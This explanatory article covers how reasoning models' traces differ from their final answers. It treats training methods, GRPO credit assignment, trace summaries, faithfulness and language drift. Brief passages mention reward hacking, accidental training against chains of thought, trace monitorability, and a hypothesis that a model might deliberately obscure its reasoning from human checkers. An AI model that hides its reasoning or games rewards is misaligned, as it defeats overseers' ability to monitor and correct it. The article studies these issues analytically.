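# Why the reasoning traces of language models read differently from their final answers

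## Reasoning traces, final answers and how models are trained to write them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives the user a final answer. OpenAI's o1 first showed how much this approach could achieve, but OpenAI kept its traces and training method private. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released R1 with readable traces, downloadable weights and an account of its training. Much of what outsiders know about traces comes from R1.

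*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with an ordinary model, GPT-4o, on a simple mathematics problem. GPT-4o followed a single approach and did not check its result. R1 tried several approaches, kept checking its work, and ended with a summary of the best solution. A trace like R1's may ramble, repeat itself, change language or, rarely, become unreadable, while the answer after it is tidy. Explaining this contrast requires knowing how a model produces text and what its training rewards.

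### Tokens and intermediate steps

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass and goes through the same number of processing layers, however long the prompt is.

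*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out what this limit implies. In a model with L layers, information can travel at most L steps within one pass. To go further, the model has to write a token and take it back in as input, so a trace of T tokens carries results through T passes in a row. One of the paper's test problems amounts to following five cups through a list of n rearrangements. A model that must answer at once has to combine all n moves within its L layers, but if it can write down the order of the cups after each move, it only has to carry out one move at a time.

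The researchers trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on problems of this kind, with lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that learned to write the running result solved problems of every length. When the researchers erased what these models had written, their accuracy fell to chance, which is one in sixty for the cups. Models without a chain succeeded only when the list was short enough for their number of layers.

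Earlier theoretical work supports this. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve, but without such steps it can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that the gain is small when the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and larger when it grows in proportion to that length.

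The evidence from real mathematics is strong but harder to interpret. When He and colleagues erased the traces of open models on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. But nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems, and a model that has learned to answer after a trace may do badly without one partly because the situation is unfamiliar.

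None of the theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* requires a trace that people can read. The computation only needs tokens that later passes of the same model can use. Ordinary prose works, and shorthand or a mixture of languages might too, so when a trace is in readable English, the main reasons must be what the model learned from and what its developers rewarded.

### One sequence with a marker in the middle

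The trace and the answer are two parts of one string of tokens. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes prompting R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, to put its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and its answer between a second pair. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a guide to software that splits the output of open models, lists think tags for R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and "analysis" and "final" channels for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The model writes these markers itself, as ordinary tokens, and the software splits the text at them.

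One network writes on both sides of the cut. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking for its Claude models, it stressed that the mode does not switch to a different model but gives "the very same model" more time. In symbols, with x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the answer, the probability of the whole output is

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Each factor is a product of next-token probabilities, all from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In the second factor, the answer depends on the trace as well as the prompt. The model can therefore use anything in the trace, even if it is clumsily worded, and write it up neatly in the answer. Because the weights are shared, training that aims only at the answer y also adjusts the network that writes the trace z. If this changes the trace, researchers call the effect spillover.

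OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, describes recent models that alternate between reasoning and visible text, instead of finishing the trace before answering, and that can reason between calls to outside tools. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation, the trace from one turn drops out of the context at the next turn unless the model called a tool. So in a chat without tool calls, a trace serves a single answer, and only the model has to be able to use it.

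### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of existing text. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage does not yet distinguish reasoning traces from final answers. The model learns the languages, notation and styles of writing that it later uses in both, including those of textbooks and forum arguments.

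Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most training pipelines. Developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them token by token. If the examples contain traces, SFT shapes the trace as directly as it shapes the answer. DeepSeek used SFT twice for R1. The first round, called a "cold start", used a few thousand examples in a conversational style. For the second, Marjanović and colleagues report that the company returned to the base model and trained it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.

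In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts at each task, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the result is correct. A program compares the number in a marked box with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI made R1-Zero by applying this method to the base model without SFT, sampling 16 attempts per question. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each update applied to the whole attempt, so the trace changed too, even though its readability didn't affect the score.

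Some developers instead score individual steps of the reasoning, so the grade depends on the text of the trace. DeepSeek chose not to use learned graders to score either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks, because it had seen models in large-scale RL find outputs that score well without being good (reward hacking).

Many requests, such as a letter of apology or advice on a holiday, have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer, and use the prediction as the score in another round of RL. The judge can be a person or another model. To train R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A reward model can score the answer, the trace or both, depending on which text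 developers give it. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, again for fear of reward hacking.

Other companies publish less. In the system card (safety document) for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". This phrase doesn't specify whether the rewards depended on the text of those chains or only on the results.

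### Answer supervision and trace supervision

Answer supervision is any training signal that developers compute from the final answer's correctness, quality, style or safety. Trace supervision is any signal they compute from the text of the trace, whether through examples, filters or rewards. R1's training used both, sometimes in the same stage.

| Signal in R1's training | Text it depends on | What it favours |
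|---|---|---|
| Example responses (SFT) | Trace and answer | The wording of the examples |
| Accuracy reward | Answer | A correct result |
| Format reward | Tags around the trace | The required layout |
| Language consistency reward | Trace | Words in the target language |
| Helpfulness reward model | Answer | Usefulness and relevance to the user |
| Safety reward model | Trace and answer | Absence of harmful content |

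DeepSeek-AI says it had the helpfulness reward model grade only the answer, to disturb the underlying reasoning as little as possible. It had the safety reward model grade both the trace and the answer because harmful content can appear in either. The format reward is a borderline case because it applies to where the trace begins and ends but not to its content.

The two terms describe only where a signal comes from. Its effects can appear in either the trace or the final answer, because every signal in the table adjusts weights used to generate both. A trace may be readable because of trace supervision, spillover from answer supervision, or patterns learned in pretraining, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

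Developers do not always know whether their training exposed reasoning traces to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents. In the largest, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's traces to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A company's statement that it does not base rewards on traces is therefore good evidence of what it intended but weaker evidence of what happened in training.

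### Raw traces and displayed summaries

Most people who have read a commercial model's "thinking" have read a rewritten version of it. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models, and its guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Developers can request a summary instead. In the guide's example, the model answers a question about the capital of France in one sentence, and the summary of its reasoning has four well-formed sentences under a bold heading. The summarizer wrote those sentences, so the raw trace could have looked quite different.

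Anthropic has also come to show less of the trace. When it launched extended thinking, users could see the raw trace. Anthropic then announced in its documentation for the Claude 4 models that the interface would return a summary. Now, according to Anthropic's *Thinking* page, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty thinking field unless the developer requests the summary.

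Google's *Gemini thinking* guide likewise describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw thoughts. Google bills for the full thoughts, although it returns only the summaries. DeepSeek, the exception among the four, returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer, and its documentation mentions no summarizing step. In DeepSeek's example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather. The last part of the trace is two plain sentences noting that the result has arrived and should go to the user, while the answer has bold type, bullet points, weather symbols and a suggestion to bring a light jacket.

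Raw traces can be obtained more reliably from open-weights models such as R1 and gpt-oss, because anyone who runs them can record every token. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host those models can pass on the raw trace, which OpenAI withholds for its own hosted models. With closed models, a neat thinking panel in a product is no evidence of what the raw trace looks like, so outsiders depend on the excerpts and measurements that developers and their invited testers publish.

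### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a reader, human or machine, can follow a trace. Faithfulness is how far the trace reports what produced the answer. A fluent trace can be unfaithful, for example by omitting a hint that determined the answer. Shorthand that is hard to read can still record every step. A trace can also be useful to a model when a person would struggle to read it. He and colleagues found that models stayed accurate after the sentences of a finished trace were shuffled, because the answer could still be recovered from them. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the trace. Safety researchers also speak of monitorability, which OpenAI defines as whether a monitor can infer safety-relevant properties of a model's behaviour from its trace. Poor legibility can make monitoring harder, but a legible trace may still mislead the monitor.

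## What differs between a trace and its answer

The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* contains several complete examples from R1's second round of SFT, each with a trace and an answer. An earlier version of R1 generated the reasoning examples. DeepSeek kept only those with correct results and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, so the remaining examples are among the more readable ones the model produced. Even so, the trace and the answer differ plainly in style.

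### One problem written up twice

In the mathematics example, n positive numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

For exactly one n, Sₙ is a whole number. The task is to find that n, which is 12.

The trace begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The model then writes that sums of square roots often have to do with distances. Each root is the long side of a right-angled triangle, and laid end to end, the long sides form a path 17 units across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² units up. The model writes that the path could be a single straight line, but then that it can't change the number of segments, and it switches to calculus with the word "Alternatively".

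The objection was mistaken. All n segments can lie along the straight line, so Sₙ is the length of that line, √(n⁴ + 17²). The model gets the same formula only after long algebra with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for minimizing a quantity under a constraint. It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks the derivation in a numbered list, and decides it "seems to check out". It stops again to confirm that 17² is 289.

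If Sₙ is a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The model tries both ways of factoring 289. It rejects 17 × 17, which would make n zero, and 1 × 289 gives m = 145 and n = 12. It puts 12 back into the formula and gets 145 again. Finally, it checks whether 12 is the only solution. The factoring had already proved this, but the model relies instead on the problem's statement that the solution is unique.

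The answer after the trace states the problem, names the method, gives the formula and factors 289, in that order and without hesitation. It leaves out:

- the objection to the straight line and the change of method
- nearly all the algebra, which shrinks to a sentence beginning "We find that"
- the recheck of the derivation and of 17²
- the reason for rejecting 17 × 17 (the answer just calls the other pair "valid")
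- the substitution of 12 back into the formula
- the question of whether 12 is the only solution

Some of these omissions make the answer less useful to the reader. Anyone who wants to know why 17 × 17 fails has to work it out or open the trace. The answer also still mentions horizontal and vertical distances, left over from the geometric idea, though its argument no longer depends on geometry.

### From working notes to unreadable text

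The table lists how the trace differs from the answer, starting with the differences that give readers the least trouble. The examples come from the n = 12 problem, except in the formatting row, which uses a coding example from the same appendix.

| Feature | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | Mostly "I", with some "we" in the algebra | "We" throughout |
| Fillers and self-address | "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" | None |
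| Formatting | Plain paragraphs, with program lines typed straight into the text | Headings, numbered points, bold labels and a code block |
| Length | Several times that of the answer | A few short paragraphs |
| False starts | The straight-line idea, which the model takes up and drops | Only the method that worked |
| Repeated checking | The derivation, 17² and the final result | None |
| Clipped sentences | "so total sum is", "Plugged back into" | Full sentences |

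The first three features hardly affect whether a person can follow the text. False starts matter more, because a reader who skims may mistake an abandoned line of reasoning for a conclusion. Clipped sentences are easy to complete when the equation is next to them, but they get harder as more words are left out. Traces that switch languages are harder to follow, those that use words in unfamiliar senses are harder still, and gibberish is the hardest.

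Most published traces are largely coherent. Marjanović and colleagues report that R1 occasionally produces incoherent text, and they associate this with very long inputs or traces.

Length depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek's supervised fine-tuning examples average 6,094 tokens for mathematics but 1,420 for general requests, counting trace and answer together. The trace is usually longer than the answer, but on a trivial question the answer can be longer. In a sample response to 5 + 4 that DeepSeek gave a model to imitate, the trace has three sentences, while the answer has a heading, two numbered steps and a boxed result.

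Answers can also be repetitive. The coding answer describes the same three functions under both "Approach" and "Explanation". It leaves out two questions the model considered in the trace: whether capital letters matter and what to do with an empty word.

Answers tend to follow a formula, too. The n = 12 answer opens "To solve the problem, we need to", and the coding answer opens with almost the same words. In an example from Marjanović and colleagues, R1's answer to a competition problem also opens this way, even though the trace before it includes a claim to have struggled "for hours" and ends in an admitted guess. The model evidently opens answers this way out of habit, whether or not the reasoning went well.

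### The stages of R1's traces

When Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces by hand, they repeatedly found the same four stages. In the problem definition, the model restates the task and identifies what it has to find. In what they call the bloom cycle, it breaks the problem into parts, solves them and reaches an interim answer. In the reconstruction cycles that follow, which often begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively", it reconsiders an assumption or tries another approach. In the final decision, it expresses confidence and gives the result.

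One of their examples is a primary-school problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. R1 has to find the total number of bolts. It gets 3 in the bloom cycle, then rechecks what "half that much" refers to three more times, gets 3 each time, and ends with "I think I'm confident now". The final answer sets out the sum in three numbered steps.

The researchers then had GPT-4o label the stages in 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task: mathematics, questions with supplied and sometimes misleading information, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. The definition and the final decision were each about the same length across tasks, and the main difference was how much reconstruction R1 did. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to shrink, with a longer one roughly every five cycles, though this varied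 a lot between problems.

When a later cycle was long, it usually contained a new way of breaking up the problem. When it was short, R1 either dropped a new idea or went back over an old one, which the researchers call rumination. They show both kinds of cycle in a problem about seating eight people at a round table with three of them together. R1 reached the correct number, 720, early on. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240, returned to that calculation in cycle 13, and had arrived at 480 by cycle 20. The researchers could not tell how R1 chooses between contradictory results.

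They measured rumination in two ways. One was the share of five-word sequences that repeat within a trace. The other was the diversity of its vocabulary,

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

where N is the number of words in the trace and p(w) is the fraction of them that are the word w. H equals 1 if no word occurs twice and falls as words recur. On harder mathematics problems, repetition rose and diversity fell. Some of this may be an effect of length, since harder problems tend to produce longer traces and any long text on one subject reuses its words. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because rumination across the four kinds of task did not track the total length of the trace.

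R1 often re-examines a claim just after saying it is sure of it, so its expressions of confidence are a poor guide to when it will stop. Similarly, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that when one model wrote a sentence stating its final answer, the trace ended immediately afterwards only 57% of the time. With a long input, this rose to 68%, and the text before the first candidate answer became 12.4% shorter and the text after it 36.1% shorter. The amount of rechecking therefore depends on the surrounding context as well as on the problem.

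More checking doesn't always help. Marjanović and colleagues show a case where R1 found the correct product of two nine-digit numbers, failed to confirm it, and gave a wrong answer.

### How far other models share the pattern

The same team later looked at two other open models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Qwen3's traces went through the same four stages as R1's, used the same "Wait" and "Hmm", and were even longer. On a problem that asked for the sum of three values of a function, Qwen3 worked out the sum, recalculated each value, and then listed the values again before finishing. The gpt-oss trace on the same problem is a column of aligned equations with two short lines of instruction, and could pass for a final answer. The team found that gpt-oss's traces were generally much shorter than those of the other two models and had no loops or interjections.

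*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using seven models and 3,138 mathematics problems. Another model divided each trace into steps and sorted the steps by the kind of thinking involved, using Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research. Two people who labelled a sample of 1,633 steps agreed closely with the automatic labels.

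Most of the models recalled facts and interpreted the question early in a trace, calculated in the middle, and checked increasingly often towards the end. Checking and judging made up between 9.3% and 25.6% of all steps, depending on the model, with R1 at 18.6%. In the two Qwen3 models, checking and judging made up about half the steps near the end of a trace. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did little checking at any point, and towards the end it mostly recalled facts or restated the question.

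Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also describe the final outputs as cognitively compressed relative to the traces. This fits the n = 12 example, where much of what the answer leaves out is checking. Their labels describe what a step does, not how the model words it, so they can't show whether the seven models share R1's chatty manner.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary models spend most of a response carrying out a solution and generally move forward, while reasoning models loop repeatedly between exploring and checking. The final answer to the n = 12 problem resembles an ordinary model's response in this respect.

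### Drafts and finished text

Much of this gap comes from when the model writes each text. When it wrote "Wait, that seems too simplified", the model had a formula that might have been wrong and still had to find n. By the time it began the answer, the whole solution was in its context.

The model also cannot delete anything, so it can only retract a line by writing another one after it. False starts therefore stay visible in the trace, but the model can leave them out of the answer.

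People's rough work differs from their finished text for the same reason. Someone solving a problem on scrap paper tries things and crosses out what fails, then writes up only the method that worked, because that is what the reader needs.

Speech may be an even closer comparison, since a speaker can't cross anything out. Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while solving a task. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with 640 people playing a number game. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud on 30 problems that need no special knowledge, with a median length of 326 words. People can ramble as R1 does, but they seem to do it more briefly, at least on problems of that kind.

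If models do their untidy work in the trace, removing the trace should push some of that work into the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Beyond Correctness*. They ran 25 model configurations on 2,415 questions about images, with thinking on and off, and had a judge model check only the text meant for the user for four faults: draft analysis or self-correction (which they call chain-of-thought leakage), needless repetition, contradictions, and a show of reasoning that adds nothing. Faults were more common with thinking off, by up to 48.64 percentage points, and leakage and repetition were the most frequent.

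The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues built their test from prompts that tended to cause such faults, and paid particular attention to difficult responses written without thinking. They also tested which models could judge these faults. One model, Hy3, scored 90.2 out of 100 against human labels for leakage but only 57.4 for contradictions, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers attribute the difference to explicit cues in the wording of leaked reasoning, which make it easy to recognize.

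The difference between drafting and presenting explains false starts, most of the extra length, and a first round of checking. It also fits the finding that rumination increases with difficulty. It doesn't explain as well why the trace returns to "half that much" a fourth time, when nothing was still in doubt. Drafting doesn't require a chatty voice either, since gpt-oss's traces don't have one. In the 5 + 4 example, the trace uses "I" and the answer uses "we", even though there was nothing to work out. DeepSeek chose the conversational "I" for R1's traces.

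Reaching a result in the trace doesn't guarantee a tidy answer. R1-Zero, which was trained without example responses, gave only the result after its trace, with no explanation. DeepSeek had to teach R1 to include a stepwise solution in its answers.

Uncertainty explains why a trace contains "Wait", but not why it contains gibberish, a Chinese word in an English calculation, or an ordinary word used in a sense that readers don't know. The n = 12 trace is full of doubt but stays in plain English throughout. R1 sometimes produces gibberish in very long contexts, which Marjanović and colleagues suggest may be memorized training text or a result of language drift, in which a model's usage gradually moves away from ordinary language during training.

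## Rewarding only the correct result

R1-Zero is the clearest public example of a model that learned to reason from rewards for correct results. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model had no example traces to copy. Anything odd about its traces must come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, or both.

### The rewards and the update rule

The prompt told R1-Zero to put tags around its trace and its answer but gave no advice on how to reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

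The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, and the format reward was given for using the tags.

DeepSeek turned these rewards into weight updates with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question q, the model writes a group of G outputs, o₁ to o_G, each containing a trace and an answer. R1-Zero's groups had 16. If output i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

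Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage is positive for outputs that beat their group's average and negative for those that fall below it. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ to increase

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ]

with ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q). The symbols mean the following:

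- E is the average over questions and over the groups of outputs that the model writes for them.
- π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the current model gives to output oᵢ, and π_old(oᵢ | q) is the probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. Their ratio ρᵢ starts at 1 and rises as the output becomes more likely.
- The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Together with min, it removes the incentive to push an output's probability further once it has already moved a long way.
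- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref. The number β sets how heavily this distance counts against the model.

### Why stray phrases share the credit

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and the first two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four attempts use the tags properly, the format reward raises every score equally, so the advantages don't change.

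Because an output's probability is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Leaving aside the KL term, the first update therefore moves the weights in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(token t of oᵢ | q and the tokens before it)

where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the expression after it fastest. The same Aᵢ multiplies every token in the output. If the first attempt contains the decisive step and, three lines later, a phrase that has nothing to do with the problem, both get +1. If the third attempt contains nine sound steps and one slip, all ten get −1.

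Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, describe the same problem in logical reasoning, where correct answers can follow invalid steps and wrong answers can follow valid ones. They trained models on individually checkable steps and report average improvements of 6.39% with Qwen3 and 5.00% with Llama-3.1 on six benchmarks. These results suggest that rewarding only the final answer can reduce accuracy as well as readability.

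Many of the mistakes cancel out over a long run. A phrase that appears as often in wrong attempts as in correct ones gets pushed down about as often as up. It spreads only if it appears more often in the correct ones, either by chance or because it tends to follow good reasoning. Chance has the most influence on hard questions. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, that attempt's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each failure's is about −0.26. Everything in that attempt gets nearly four times the push it would get if half the group had succeeded.

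An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can assign credit more finely because it trains a second network to estimate, at each token, the reward still to come. DeepSeek decided against it partly because the second network is usually about as large as the model. The researchers also argue that such estimates are unreliable for long traces, since the model may later retract what it wrote at the start. They add that PPO's usual KL penalty accumulates token by token and so may discourage long outputs, a problem GRPO's version avoids.

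### What R1-Zero learned to write

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. As the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 climbed, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. Presumably longer attempts reached the right answer more often. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens.

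Words associated with second thoughts also became more common during training. DeepSeek-AI counted ten of them, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found a five- to sevenfold increase, though longer traces probably account for part of it. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through its algebra.

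DeepSeek-AI also reports that the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1-Zero's bare answers were no more polished than its traces, because an explanation would not have increased the reward. Outcome rewards alone therefore didn't create the contrast between an untidy trace and a tidy answer, since they didn't depend on the style of either text.

Other experiments show that a correct result does not guarantee good reasoning in the trace. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained transformers from scratch on traces that a program could check for validity. When they applied GRPO, the models solved more problems, but their traces did not become more valid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that outcome rewards also do not ensure that an outside verifier can reach the same answer from the trace.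 A small round of SFT on good traces before RL helped a lot, as did adding a reward for the trace's qualities, which kept accuracy the same.

### Where "wait" came from

DeepSeek-AI presents the rise of "wait" as a sign that the model taught itself to reconsider. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) tested whether RL usually introduces the word. It examined 18 runs in which developers applied RL directly to base models that hardly ever used "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used the word four times in almost 2.4 million tokens.

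OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of its training, shows where the word "wait" can come from. After pretraining, the model wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage on more selected data that included reasoning traces. When the developers then applied outcome-based RL to the finished base model, the rate went from 4.9 to 12.4.

OLMo-3's use of "wait" also changed during RL. At first, a comma followed 88.9% of occurrences, as in "Wait, is that correct?", but by the end only 37.5%. Sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, and chains of "Wait, wait" became more common. Kou and colleagues compare this to the way words in human languages wear down as they turn into grammatical markers.

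After RL, however, the model still used "wait" more often after errors than after correct steps. The researchers gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error added, and recorded how often "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After an error, this rose from 47.1% before RL to 73.7% afterwards. After correct steps, it rose from 19.9% to 25.4%, so false alarms also became more common.

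Other runs with the same kind of reward reduced the use of "Wait" or eliminated it. Kou and colleagues applied their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, to the OLMo-3 base model. After 400 steps, the word's rate was 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times in the developers' run. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces full of "Wait", until it used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, and then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens. It also nearly disappeared when the researchers allowed much longer responses, so pressure to be brief wasn't the cause.

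So rewarding correct results doesn't inherently favour "wait". R1-Zero may have inherited the word, since DeepSeek-AI says that its base model saw a lot of reasoning text in pretraining, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI models. This explanation is uncertain because Kou and colleagues ran RL only on models with up to 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's has 671 billion. They also found one exception, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that almost never used "wait" before RL but began to use it during training. They suspect that this model had also picked up the word in pretraining.

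### Six explanations for odd text

"Wait" is an ordinary English word used in its ordinary sense, but some models trained with outcome rewards also write text that no reader can follow. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) lists six possible causes and explains what we should expect to see if each is right.

| Explanation | How the odd text arises | What it predicts |
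|---|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Words gain new senses that help the model reach correct results | Removing the odd text does great harm to accuracy |
| Accidental by-products | Useless text happens to accompany good reasoning and shares its reward | Removing it does little or no harm |
| Context refresh | Filler puts distance between the model and a line of thought that isn't working | The text comes in long blocks, and removing it does some harm |
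| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from people who may read it | Odd text is more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | Usage wanders because no reward holds it in place | Penalizing odd text costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines become active together and get in each other's way | Odd text appears on unusual questions and doesn't grow much during training |

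If the first explanation is right and the odd text is a new working language, its word frequencies should probably follow the same pattern as in human languages, where frequency falls in a regular way from the most common word to the rarest. Filler need not follow this pattern. If the context refresh explanation is right, models that can use tools should produce less odd text, because calling a tool is another way to get unstuck.

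The explanation from accidental by-products follows most directly from how GRPO assigns credit. Suppose a model makes a good step on a hard problem, repeats a word by accident, and then finishes correctly. The update makes both the step and the repetition more likely. In particular, it makes the repetition more likely after a step of that kind, so the two will tend to occur together again, and the repetition will again receive credit. Drift doesn't need even this strong a link with success, since it could come from chance differences between the model's correct and incorrect attempts.

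1a3orn finds deliberate obfuscation hard to believe unless developers adjust the model's behaviour in response to what its traces contain, because otherwise nothing would teach it to hide its reasoning. Drift is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because penalising unusual language seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. R1's accuracy fell slightly when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language.

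The six causes can also follow one another. Odd text might begin as a by-product, survive because it sometimes helps the model when it is stuck, and later become part of how the model reasons. An experiment that removes the odd text could therefore give different results at different points in the same model's training.

*CWM*, a report from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025), fits the idea that chance successes play a part. It describes a 32-billion-parameter model that the team trained with RL on mathematics, coding and longer software engineering tasks. According to a passage quoted in the discussion under 1a3orn's post, gibberish usually lowers the reward and so declines early in RL, but it can increase later, when some attempts that contain it succeed and the updates reinforce them. The team saw this mostly in software engineering, where the model takes a long series of actions and a single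 reward has to cover the most text.

### What keeps traces close to ordinary language

An outcome reward puts no limit on how strange a trace can become. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove this formally. With x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the correct answer, the expected reward is the probability of that answer, summed over all the traces that could lead to it:

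π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

A model can keep this sum high with any traces, as long as the right answer follows them. Sullivan and Koller measure language drift as the KL divergence between human writing and the model's output, and show that drift has no upper bound under outcome rewards. Drift is bounded under SFT because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples.

A second theorem holds that limiting drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. This is much weaker than a proof that readable traces reduce accuracy, because the measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. The measure also becomes infinite if the model never writes something that people sometimes write. A model that reasoned in perfect English and was always right would have infinite drift, because people are sometimes wrong. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this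 theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people can't solve, a human-like trace followed by a correct answer would have to mean something other than what it appears to mean.

The first theorem shows what outcome rewards permit, but in practice several things keep the language from changing much. The most important is probably that training starts with a pretrained model, which produces mostly ordinary language, and RL can only reinforce text that the model produces. Sullivan and Koller cite research suggesting that RL tends to find solutions close to the original model. They suspect that this holds only when the model can already more or less do the task, and that unfamiliar tasks lead to both new ways of solving problems and new habits of language.

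To test this, they trained three small base models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, using either RL or SFT. They then cut each trace short at ten points and had three other models guess the answer it would reach, without seeing the question. They treated traces whose answers were easier to guess as more legible. For Llama and Gemma, the RL traces were less legible than the SFT traces, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before this training, compared with about 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Most of Qwen's improvement from RL came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

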